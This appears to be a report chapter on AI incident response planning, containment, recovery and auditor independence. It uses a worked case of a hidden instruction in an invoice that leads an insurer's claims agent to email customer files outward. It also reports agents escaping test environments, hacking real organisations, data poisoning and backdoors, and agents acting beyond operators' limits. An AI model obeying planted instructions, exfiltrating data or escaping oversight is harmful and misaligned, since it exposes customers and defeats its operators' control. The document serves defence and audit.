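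## Response and recovery plans for AI incidents

Staff need a written plan of who does what before they can rehearse a response. US organisations usually start from SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response. It was not designed for AI agents, so organisations have to add steps such as revoking an agent's keys, saving its prompts and deciding whether a model needs retraining.

### SP 800-61 Revision 3

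NIST issued its first guide to incident response in 1991 and the first SP 800-61 in 2004. Revision 2, published in 2012, described incident response as a four-phase cycle that many plans still follow. Revision 3 replaced it in April 2025. According to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), the older guide helped organisations build incident response as a new function, while Revision 3 treats it as an integral part of cybersecurity strategy. Revision 3 is a Community Profile of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) for incident response teams in all organisations.

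| Phase in Revision 2 | Place in Revision 3 |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify and Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, with some of the analysis under Respond |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond and Recover |
| Post-incident activity | The Improvement Category of Identify (ID.IM), which collects lessons from every stage |

This suits auditors, who can use one Profile for both the defences and the response. However, Revision 3 has fewer step-by-step instructions, because NIST decided that such details differ too much between technologies, and change too often, for a fixed document. Organisations therefore also need playbooks, which are short procedures for particular types of incident.

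NIST is now working out what to add for AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote in *AI Incident Management*, called on the government to promote adding AI to existing incident response practice. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. In an abstract for the workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, argued that every phase of the old incident response cycle needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists as future work an update of SP 800-61 and clearer responsibilities for those who develop, deploy and use models.

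Other organisations have published playbooks in the meantime. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) follows Revision 3 and separates the duties of AI providers from those of their customers. OWASP has a guide to incidents involving generative AI. The AI collaboration playbook that CISA tested in its second exercise covers cooperation between organisations, so it helps with deciding whom to call but not with stopping an agent.

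### One hour of tool calls

Suppose a repair shop's invoice contains a hidden instruction. An insurer's AI claims agent reads it at 14:00 on a Saturday and saves it in its notes for later claims. From then on, the agent emails a copy of every claim file it handles to an outside address. It can open only one customer's file at a time, but it moves from file to file, making 20 tool calls a minute.

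| Time | Event | Tool calls so far |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent reads the invoice and saves the instruction | 0 |
| 14:45 | An analyst notices the emails | 900 |
| 14:50 | The duty manager declares an incident | 1,000 |
| 15:00 | IT stops the agent | 1,200 |

The number of actions to review is the rate of tool calls multiplied by the total time to notice and stop the agent:

20 × (45 + 15) = 1,200

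The insurer met its containment target of fifteen minutes, but the agent made three quarters of its calls before anyone noticed. Cutting containment to five minutes would still have allowed 1,000 calls, while noticing after ten minutes would have allowed 500. A plan that sets a target only for containment therefore omits detection time, which matters most in this case.

Reviewing the agent's calls at two minutes each would take one person 40 hours. Staff can begin with the calls that sent, changed or paid for something, but they can't ignore the rest, because the files the agent opened show what data it could have disclosed. If each claim takes about 40 calls, the incident affects about 30 customers.

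The 1,200 figure is also a minimum. Staff may later find that the agent read an earlier invoice with the same instruction, and a single call may have set off further actions in other systems, such as a payment request.

### Detection, triage and declaration

Megas and colleagues recommend analysing unusual inputs to AI systems as possible incidents. At the insurer, a simpler signal would be an email from the agent to an address that is not in the claim. Software can check this without interpreting any text and could probably have raised an alert within a minute or two.

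Some reports will come from outside the organisation, perhaps from a customer or a company whose systems the agent has reached. The plan should provide a contact point that someone monitors, including at weekends.

Triage means deciding which reports are genuine and which are most urgent. Megas and colleagues call for separate criteria and new categories for AI incidents. Nelson distinguishes incidents in which AI is the target from those in which it deceives people, for example by writing better phishing emails. An agent may also malfunction. At 14:45 the analyst cannot tell which has happened, because nobody has read the agent's notes. The plan should therefore let the analyst assign a provisional category. It should base urgency on whether the agent is still acting and whether anyone can undo what it does, because the analyst can already see both.

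If the security office uses an AI tool to rank incidents, a person should review its classifications. Megas and colleagues advise passing mistakes to human analysts early.

NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of security policy and events that endanger the confidentiality of information "without lawful authority". A hurried manager might decide that an agent working within its permissions has such authority, and so not declare an incident. To prevent this, the insurer can write into its criteria that an unexplained disclosure counts as an incident whatever permissions the account had.

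In many organisations a senior manager declares the incident, so the plan needs a deputy who can also do this on Saturdays. The plan should also let the analyst pause the AI agent before anyone declares an incident, since a false alarm would delay some claims by only a few minutes.

### Containment

For incidents that affect AI systems, Megas and colleagues think the usual methods of containment still work but have become more important because AI can act faster than people. Elsewhere in the same row, they suggest quickly reducing a compromised agent's autonomy or privileges to a trusted state. For the claims agent, IT could take these steps:

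- pause the agent, along with any scheduled jobs or other agents that could restart it
- revoke its credentials, including access tokens that remain valid after a password change
- disable its email and payment tools in the systems that provide them
- block its network connections
- freeze its stored notes and any fine-tuning (further training on the insurer's own data), so that nothing from the incident influences the next version.

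Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because it may not obey. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) rightly points out that older plans assume a human adversary, but it describes containing a model as correcting its behaviour. That correction belongs to recovery, because it may take weeks, whereas IT can revoke a key in seconds.

IT can revoke only the keys it knows about. Saul (2026) recommends listing each AI system's accounts, keys and delegated permissions before an incident, and mapping where its data goes. The pilot copy of the claims agent that the auditor found in October had its own working credentials. If IT had disabled only the main account, that copy would have kept running.

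Saul also recommends a decision tree for containment that covers what staff can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. At the insurer, one branch might disable the email tool but leave the agent sorting claims, which would be tempting after a storm. Stopping the agent completely is safer while the cause is unknown, because it may still have harmful instructions that involve other tools.

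Attackers' use of automation leaves little time for such discussions. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites a security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. Another firm found that data theft took 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated. The FBI advises organisations to decide in advance which protections act automatically, who can act without waiting, and which decisions stay with the person responsible for the service.

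CISA gave similar advice in December 2026. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency had seen intrusions across government and critical infrastructure, and that it urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation.

The FBI also describes a small test in which an organisation picks one service, an everyday task that people do with it, and two protections. It tries each protection, then repeats the task to check that the service still works. The insurer could disable the agent's email tool, then check whether a customer can still submit a claim and get a reply from an adjuster. Managers who know that the manual process works will probably be more willing to stop the agent in a real incident.

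### Evidence and the supplier

For securing AI systems, the draft Cyber AI Profile gives top priority to only two of the 21 outcomes under Respond and Recover. Both concern investigation, one being to find an incident's cause (RS.AN-03), which may need new tools and expertise, and the other to preserve incident data (RS.AN-07).

A copy of the server's disk may not be enough to explain what an agent did. Investigators also need the records an auditor would use, such as prompt logs, tool-call logs and the model version, as well as the agent's stored notes and the operator's instructions in force at the time.

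For a model the insurer trains itself, Megas and colleagues add the dataset version, the training date and the hyperparameters (settings that control training). Without these, nobody can work out which versions of the model were trained on a suspect record.

IT has to start preserving evidence during containment. Some agents lose their working memory when they restart, and an administrator who deletes a hidden instruction from an agent's notes may destroy the best evidence of what happened. IT should first copy the notes and logs to storage that the agent cannot alter, then record who made the copy and when.

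Some of the evidence may exist only on the supplier's systems. Megas and colleagues recommend coordinating with outside providers during the response (RS.MA-01). The insurer should ask the model's supplier to preserve its logs, say whether it has changed the model recently, and check whether other customers have reported the same behaviour. The plan should include a phone number that someone at the supplier answers even at weekends. It should also state which company can revoke each key, because each may assume that the other will do it.

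The insurer may want AI to help read 1,200 tool calls. SANS, which trains security professionals, asks in its readiness self-check whether an organisation could switch to computing capacity it controls if a model provider refused to process incident material. Such refusals are plausible because incident logs can contain attack code, and a provider's filters may not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The fallback system should be ready before an incident, since buying one could take weeks.

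### Removing the cause and restoring service

Recovery from an AI incident can be as simple as restoring data from a backup or changing credentials. Megas and colleagues note that harder cases may require going back to an older version of the software, and the hardest may require completely retraining the model. The choice depends largely on where the harmful material ended up.

| Cause | Likely remedy | Does the model need retraining? |
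|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an email or document | Remove it from the agent's notes and limit what the agent can do | No |
| False documents in a collection that the model searches | Restore a clean copy of the collection | No |
| Stolen credentials | Issue new ones and check what the thief changed | Only if the thief altered training data or the model |
| Poisoned data in the organisation's own fine-tuning | Return to a version from before the data arrived | Yes, if no clean version exists or the clean one is too old |
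| Poisoned data in the supplier's original training | Use a corrected model from the supplier, or switch to another | Yes, by the supplier |

The insurer's incident belongs in the first row. Returning to an earlier model would not solve the problem, because that model might well follow the same instruction. IT needs to remove the hidden instruction from the notes, search the mailbox for similar invoices, and restrict the email tool to addresses in the claim. The restriction matters most because it also limits the damage from future hidden instructions.

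An earlier version is more useful when the fault arrived with an update or new training data. Suppose investigators find 400 false records that somebody added to the fraud model's training data in June. Deleting the records would not change a model that has already learned from them, so the insurer has to find out which versions were trained on them. If the April version is clean, the insurer can restore it and compare its decisions with those of human adjusters on recent claims. If it performs too badly, or no clean version remains, the insurer has to retrain the model without the false records.

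Keeping the June model just because it passes a test would be risky, since a test can easily miss a backdoor. Megas and colleagues recommend checking restored models for residual poisoning and confirming that they perform as expected. However, they give this advice only in the column on AI used for cyber defence (RC.RP-05). In the column on securing AI systems, they say that standard practices apply, as they do for 14 of the 21 outcomes under Respond and Recover.

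Backups need the same scrutiny. SANS also asks whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could say only that it had found no evidence of tampering. To prove it, the insurer could record a hash of each model and dataset when it approves them, and store the hashes elsewhere. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the April model is the one the insurer approved, but not that the model was sound when it was approved.

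Before the agent restarts, testers should feed it the original invoice several times in a copy of the live system. The plan should name the person who authorises the restart and the conditions they must check. For the first weeks after the restart, the insurer could have adjusters approve every email before the agent sends it.

### Notification and lessons

Thirty customers' files may have gone to a stranger, so the insurer has to find out quickly which notification duties apply. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A review that takes one person 40 working hours would not finish in time. The insurer can assign more reviewers and can also notify the authority first and supply details later. The plan should specify who makes that decision.

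AI can draft the notices, but Megas and colleagues suggest that a person review those with legal implications. Customers will probably want to know what the agent disclosed and whether it is still handling their claims. Staff also need to know which version of the model is back in service.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reports to a designated government body from the ongoing exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. The insurer's lawyers would handle the formal reports, while its security staff could share the wording of the hidden instruction with other insurers that may receive the same invoice. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second-highest priority in AI security.

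Afterwards, the insurer should add the invoice to its fixed set of attack tests and find out why detection took 45 minutes. It can start making improvements before the case is closed. For example, if staff discover on Saturday evening that the supplier's emergency number is wrong, somebody can correct the plan that night.

### The October 2026 key practices

AI systems other than claims agents have also acted against other people's interests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped test environments during the summer and hacked real organisations or websites. In July, an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test also acted against a real software project, though the institute reported no harm.

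On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The NSA (National Security Agency) is an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity. The document sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages and refers to CSF outcomes throughout. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

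| Stage | Practices | A check the insurer could make |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of staff and the organisation | Can IT stop the agent quickly, and have staff practised? |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. testing and securing the monitors | Does a harmless test email to an unknown address raise an alert? |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. shutting down undesired activity | Do staff save the agent's notes before changing them? |
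| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes | Has someone tested the new limit on the email tool? |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. notifying government; 10. sharing information publicly | Does the plan name a person for each of these tasks? |

The practices cover what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The hidden invoice would not cause a control incident, because an attacker supplied the instruction. The same hour of tool calls would be a control incident if the agent had begun to copy files without such an instruction.

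A control incident may also cause an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's system. But some control incidents may have nothing to do with computer security. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised operation of physical equipment. An insurer whose response plan covers only intrusions could miss both.

The distinction is useful in the final report, but in the first hour nobody knows who or what gave the instruction. The insurer should therefore use one shutdown procedure for both types of incident and classify the incident later.

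The agencies also define near-misses as events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without resulting in one. If the claims agent repeatedly tries to open the payroll system and a network rule blocks it, no data is lost, but staff should still investigate because the next system the agent tries may not have that rule.

Some of the advice assumes more capable agents than most insurers use. NIST, the NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also advise looking for ways an agent could copy its model or keep running without supervision. Other advice applies to almost any agent. It includes keeping a strict list of permitted network destinations and writing a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, in a form that software can enforce automatically.

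Johnson reports that the agencies also caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitoring because there was too much data for people to read. An insurer with one AI claims agent has far less data, so it can reasonably have a person read samples of the agent's log.

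The agencies also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after someone has explained the risks to them. This makes sense for a restart, but an executive should delegate the decision to make an emergency stop in advance, or the agent will keep working while staff look for an executive. *米NIST・NSA・CISA、暴走するAIエージェントの事故対応指針を公表 監視・緊急停止・証拠保全など10項目* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site, includes emergency stops, preserved logs and conditions for restarting among the points that a company's own response team can use.

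The practices have gaps as audit criteria. They call for "rapidly" blocking or ending an agent's activity but set no time limit, and the agencies have left severity scores for future work. The CSF references partly fill these gaps. For example, the practice on stopping agents refers to RS.MI-01, so the insurer can apply its existing fifteen-minute target.

### Do the practices leave victims exposed?

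The sharpest criticism comes from Parnes (2026), who argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave organisations harmed by an agent dangerously exposed. Ariel Parnes has a commercial interest in victims preparing for such incidents, as a co-founder of Mitiga, which sells incident detection and response services.

The agencies' practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties, and practice 2 includes a channel for outsiders to report control incidents and send information. Both practices are voluntary and depend on the organisation whose agent caused the harm. A reporting channel is also useless to a victim who does not know whose agent it was or has not noticed the intrusion, as was the case for two of the three organisations in Anthropic's tests.

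The criticism is largely right about what the document does for victims, although the document was meant for a different audience. A potential victim needs its own plan. SANS suggests checking whether that plan covers a supplier's internal test that breaches the organisation's systems, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. The insurer might ask the supplier for the agent's complete log, a list of the accounts and data the agent used, and confirmation that the supplier has secured or deleted any copies. The insurer should not ask for deletion until it has the evidence it needs.

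### How an auditor checks the plan

The IIA's *Auditing Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* groups the relevant controls under four objectives: planning, identifying incidents, communications, and technical response and recovery. The guide is not mandatory. It still refers to Revision 2 of SP 800-61, so an auditor can keep the four objectives but should take criteria from Revision 3.

The IIA suggests checking whether the plan describes important systems or contains only general statements. The auditor could look up the claims agent and expect to find its owner, its accounts, its supplier's emergency number and the steps for stopping it. A statement that staff will "contain affected systems" would not be enough.

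The IIA also suggests comparing the plan with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques in 14 categories. This works well for conventional attacks, but for attacks on AI the auditor should also use ATLAS, a separate MITRE catalogue that Megas and colleagues cite throughout the draft Profile. The October practices can fill the remaining gap, harm without an attacker. The IIA's guide to insider threats covers incidents that arise from properly authorised internal accounts. The guide is probably aimed at employees, but the claims agent has such an account too.

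The auditor can assess how staff identify incidents by reconstructing the timeline of a past incident from the original logs: the first harmful action, the alert, the declaration and the end of the activity. The incident report may begin at the alert and leave out the 45 minutes before it. If the insurer has declared no AI incidents all year, the auditor should read a sample of the alerts that staff closed as false alarms.

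The auditor checks communications partly by calling the listed numbers to see who answers. The IIA notes that responders may need other channels if the organisation's email or phones are compromised. With an AI agent, email can be compromised while appearing to work normally. The claims agent reads a mailbox, so responders should not discuss the incident in that mailbox until IT has cut off the agent's access. The auditor also checks whether the insurer met its external reporting duties and gave the people affected accurate information in time.

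For technical recovery, the IIA accepts tabletop exercises as evidence of a plan's design and of staff awareness, but considers full-scale simulations necessary to show that systems are properly configured and resourced. The auditor could watch IT restore the April version of the fraud model in a test environment, time the work and compare the restored model's hash with the approved one. An untested backup may lack the software the old model needs.

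The IIA says that an auditor may consider the control environment more mature if management has recently tested or used its plans. That is reasonable only if the response went well or the insurer has since corrected the faults. After the Saturday incident, the auditor should confirm that somebody identified the weakness and acted on it. The auditor can test this by having the agent's account try to email an address outside the claim and checking whether the new limit blocks it.

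## How assurance providers work with IT and stay independent

An auditor's test of the new limit on the claims agent's email is credible largely because someone else designed the limit. If the auditor had chosen the rule and helped IT configure it, a failed test would reflect badly on the auditor too. But auditors who stay away from IT until an audit begins tend to find problems late, when they are expensive to fix, and may misunderstand how the system works.

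In its 2017 framework, the IIA asks auditors to work with IT so that effective defences are in place. *Cybersecurity*, a later set of IIA briefs, sometimes goes further. It quotes Antonio Cacciapuoti, head of internal audit at an asset manager, who suggests that internal audit can take part in shaping cyber strategy. The IIA also describes an obligation to "continually champion the implementation and ongoing improvement" of zero-trust systems, but auditors who have championed a system will find it awkward to report that it does not work.

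### What the standards allow

The Global Internal Audit Standards treat responsibility for an activity more strictly than advice about it. They presume that auditors lack objectivity when giving assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Suppose an auditor spends three months in the IT department, writes the agent's access rules and returns to internal audit on 1 April 2027. Somebody else should audit those rules until 1 April 2028.

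An internal audit department does not have to wait a fixed period before giving assurance on something it has advised on. However, the head of internal audit must confirm that the nature of the advice does not impair objectivity, and must assign staff with this in mind. A large department can send a different auditor, but a department of two may have to hire someone from outside.

If the head of internal audit also runs another function, such as risk management, someone independent of the audit department must oversee any assurance work on that function. If the extra role is temporary, an independent third party must provide the assurance during that role and for 12 months afterwards.

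A twelve-month gap between working in IT and auditing it is only a rough guide for AI. An AI agent may run on several new models in that time while its access rules stay the same. An auditor who designed those rules and left IT 13 months ago would still be judging their own work, so the head of internal audit should also ask whether the auditor's design is still in use.

When an auditor gives advice, it helps to ask who made the decision. The auditor can explain the criteria, point out a gap and describe several ways to close it, but managers should choose one and record their reasons. The auditor has gone too far if they set a payment limit, approve a supplier, grant an exception to a security rule or operate a control every day.

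ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, normally requires people who have advised a company on its system to wait at least two years before auditing it. Under US government auditing standards, auditors are no longer independent if they take on management's responsibilities at the organisation they audit.

### From the first design to the retest

Suppose the claims department wants the agent to pay claims below $500 without an adjuster's approval. The auditor's advice is most useful before IT has built anything. The auditor reviews the draft design and notices that it limits each payment but not the total. If the agent can make one payment a minute, an attacker who controls it could steal almost $30,000 an hour without exceeding the limit. The auditor points this out and asks who will set a daily limit. The head of claims sets it after consulting IT and finance.

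The plan also conflicts with an agreed audit criterion that requires a named adjuster to approve every payment. Management should propose a new criterion for small claims before the launch, and the auditor should decide whether it is adequate. Otherwise, every small payment would count as a failure in the next audit.

A shared list of controls saves work for the security office and the auditor because staff can collect the evidence once for both. The IIA recommends that auditors refer to widely accepted frameworks, particularly those the IT and security teams already use. For each control, the insurer's list could give the CSF outcome, the owner, the expected evidence and the date of the last test.

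Writing the list may also expose rules that exist only by custom. Michael Echols, who runs a cybersecurity company, told the IIA about a client whose best practice was to keep work email addresses off social media, although no official policy required it. An auditor would struggle to report a breach of such a rule. However, both sides may overlook anything missing from a shared list, such as the pilot copy of the claims agent, so the auditor still needs to search for AI systems independently.

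Joint risk workshops bring in people who know how the work is done in practice. Bradley Niedzielski, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, recommends a team from internal audit, risk management, IT, cybersecurity and other functions to follow developments in AI and update defences. Niedzielski also suggests that auditors ask how they would attack the organisation, given what they know about it. At the insurer, an adjuster might mention that nobody checks for repeated small claims from one address until the end of the quarter. The auditor can lead the discussion, but managers should rate the risks and choose the responses, because otherwise a later audit would partly depend on the auditor's own estimates.

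Justin Headley, who advises companies on risk, recommends telling IT early about the scope and the planned tests. This is sensible for most of an audit, but the auditor should keep some details secret, such as which claims are in the sample and the night of the shutdown drill. Likewise, an auditor who observes a response exercise should not prepare the scenario with staff who will take part.

Read-only access to the logs lets auditors select evidence themselves instead of relying on IT to do it. The insurer should limit and record this access, because the logs contain customers' medical details and an attacker could steal an auditor's password. Permanent access can also change the auditor's role. Cacciapuoti suggests that auditors use AI to monitor data continuously instead of relying on periodic audits. If the auditor's software flags strange payments every morning and IT comes to depend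 on it, internal audit is operating a control that it should be assessing. The insurer could give the software to the security office and have the auditor test it.

Once the auditor and IT have agreed on an action, its owner should enter it, with the deadline, in the system where IT plans its other work. Headley notes that IT teams often have so many demands from the business that cybersecurity is not always a top priority, so an action that appears only in an audit report is easy to postpone. IT chooses the remedy. The auditor judges whether it deals with the cause, then repeats the original test. If the auditor suggested the remedy, another auditor should do the retest.

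Regular meetings with IT between audits also help. The auditor may learn that IT plans to connect the agent to a new database while there is still time to ask about the agent's permissions.

### Who decides, builds, advises and checks

The head of claims owns the agent, decides whether to use it and accepts the remaining risk, within limits that the board sets. The table shows how the insurer could divide the other work.

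| Party | Decides | Builds or operates | Advises | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security office | Security rules for agents, and exceptions to them | Monitoring and alerts | IT and the AI team on secure design | Whether other departments follow the rules |
| IT | How to configure accounts and networks within the rules | Accounts, network limits, backups and the shutdown procedure | Claims managers on cost and feasibility | Its own changes before release |
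| AI team | Which models and tools to propose | The agent and its instructions | Claims managers on what the model cannot do reliably | The agent's behaviour after each update |
| Legal | Whether a duty to notify applies | Contract terms | Managers on liability and personal data | Suppliers' contracts |
| Suppliers | When to change their own products, within the contract | The model and its filters | Customers on safe settings and known flaws | Their own controls, sometimes through outside auditors |
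| Internal audit | What to test and what to conclude | Nothing | Managers on gaps and criteria | Design, operation and completed actions |

Everyone in the last column does useful checks, but within the insurer only internal audit is independent of management. The auditor can use the security office's reviews as evidence after testing a few of them.

In a small company, one administrator may set the rules, build the agent and watch the alerts. Separating these roles on paper would achieve little. The company would do better to pay an outsider to test the agent's permissions once a year.

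### How the results reach the board

Findings about the agent can reach the board by two routes. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board, while managers report their own view of the risk through the executives. The board needs both accounts, because managers know more about the business and auditors have less reason to play down a problem.

NIST is revising its advice on the managers' route. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft of 22 October, concentrates on using technology risk registers as input to an enterprise risk profile. A risk register is a list of risks with their likelihood, impact, owners and planned responses. An enterprise risk profile gives senior leaders a view of the most important risks of every kind. At the insurer, the process could work as follows:

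1. IT enters the risk that a hidden instruction could make the agent disclose customers' files.
2. A risk manager restates it in terms that the whole company uses, such as money lost and customers affected.
3. The company's main risk register lists it alongside storms, fraud and falling investments.
4. Executives include it in the profile for the board if it is serious enough.

Information can get lost at each step. IT may rate a one-day outage as "high", while finance reserves that word for losses that threaten the company's survival. Combining registers can also reveal a risk that no single register shows. For example, five departments may each record a moderate risk from the same model supplier, when one failure there could stop all five at once.

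In an earlier companion draft, NIST counted AI as a type of technology risk, along with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains, so the insurer does not need a separate reporting system for its agent. For cybersecurity risk, NIST has a finished report by Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management*, which replaced a 2020 version. Following the CSF's Govern Function, Witte's draft makes senior leaders responsible for oversight and resources.

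An auditor can check how managers report risks to the board by following one risk from IT's register to the board's papers. If IT rated an AI agent's permissions as a serious risk but the board read that they were "under review", somebody weakened the message on the way. The auditor can report the difference but should not rewrite the entry, because the risk belongs to management.

Headley also thinks auditors can help executives and IT teams, who often misunderstand each other, to communicate. For example, an auditor can tell directors that a single email could expose any customer's file, since a score of 1 for PR.AA-05 will mean little to most of them. US public companies have another reason to inform their boards accurately, because securities rules require them to disclose material cyber incidents and regularly describe how they manage cyber risk.

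### Outside specialists and reports on suppliers

Few audit departments have someone who can test a language model by attacking it, so many will share the work with an outside firm (co-sourcing). The head of internal audit should ask whether that firm has also sold, installed or configured anything in the scope of the audit. For example, a firm that set up an insurer's monitoring should not assess whether that monitoring works.

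Besides an ISO certificate, the usual evidence for suppliers is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on the supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, related subjects such as availability and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six to twelve months, and describes the tests and any failures.

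The insurer's auditor should look for several things in a Type 2 report from the model's supplier:

- *The system.* The report may cover the supplier's office software or an older product and leave out the model service.
- *The period.* If the report ends on 30 June and the insurer's audit runs to 30 September, three months have no coverage. Suppliers often fill such gaps with a letter from their own management, which is weaker evidence.
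- *Other companies.* The report may exclude the controls of the cloud company whose computers run the model.
- *The customer's duties.* The supplier may assume that customers protect their own access keys. If the insurer does not, the supplier's good controls will not help.
- *Failures.* The overall opinion may be favourable even though some tests failed.

The SOC 2 criteria are general, so a favourable report may not cover prompt injection. The insurer needs its own tests for that.

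The next table shows how much a customer can find out about a model supplier that it cannot inspect.

| Question | What the insurer can check | What it cannot check directly |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model that the insurer tested? | The version name, and results from a fixed set of tests | Small changes that the supplier makes under the same name |
| Does the supplier train models on the insurer's data? | The contract and the account settings | What the supplier does with the data |
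| Who can copy or alter the model? | Whether an outside auditor's report covers this | Accounts and permissions inside the supplier |
| Did anyone poison the training data? | The model's behaviour in attack tests, which may miss a backdoor | The original data |
| Will the supplier report an incident in time? | The contract, and a test call to the emergency number | Whether the supplier would notice the incident |

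If nobody independent can answer a question in the last column, the auditor should say so in the report. The insurer can then rely less on the answer, for instance by sending the supplier fewer medical records.

### The outside auditors of six AI companies

Some of the largest model suppliers have promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Both the internal team and the external auditor report to the committee, so bad news does not have to pass through management first.

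The accord contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | Agreed date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards will contain, and when all the controls must work |
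| Internal team | In place by 31 December 2026 | How independent it will be of the people who run the controls |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | The criteria, the auditor's access and the date for finishing |
| Board committee | Companies aim for a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What follows if the committee finds that a company has not complied |

The security scope is only partly known. Mascellino reports that the internal controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) reports that the companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force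 Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are to cover.

Most of this concerns what the models might do to others. It is less clear whether the auditors will examine the companies' own business systems, through which Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic, or check how well the companies protect customers' data. The insurer should not accept an audit under the accord in place of a SOC 2 report until it has seen the audit's scope.

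The auditor's role is also ambiguous. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls work, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An outside firm that monitored the models every day would be operating part of the safeguards, so it could not assess them independently.

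Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already do some of these things or had previously promised them. They also quote critics, including Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that self-policing deserves so much faith. That doubt is reasonable while each company chooses and pays its auditor and sets its own minimum standards. Still, a promise to hire an auditor by a set date is easier to check than a general promise to be safe.

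Government oversight may not make up for these weaknesses. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that CISA had no visible part in the task force when Trump announced it in October. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) said in November that staff at a US government centre for AI safety, formally an independent part of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office, which also raised concerns about the centre's independence.

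### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

A recent assessment by METR, a non-profit evaluator, shows what an outsider can learn inside an AI company and how little of the evidence may become public. METR examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. This was not a cybersecurity audit, but a security auditor would face the same questions about access.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

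METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate highly uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential material could have helped competitors move faster.

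Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the redactions weaken the assurance. An outsider without access cannot repeat the work and has to trust METR's judgement. This matters more because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR partly compensates with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

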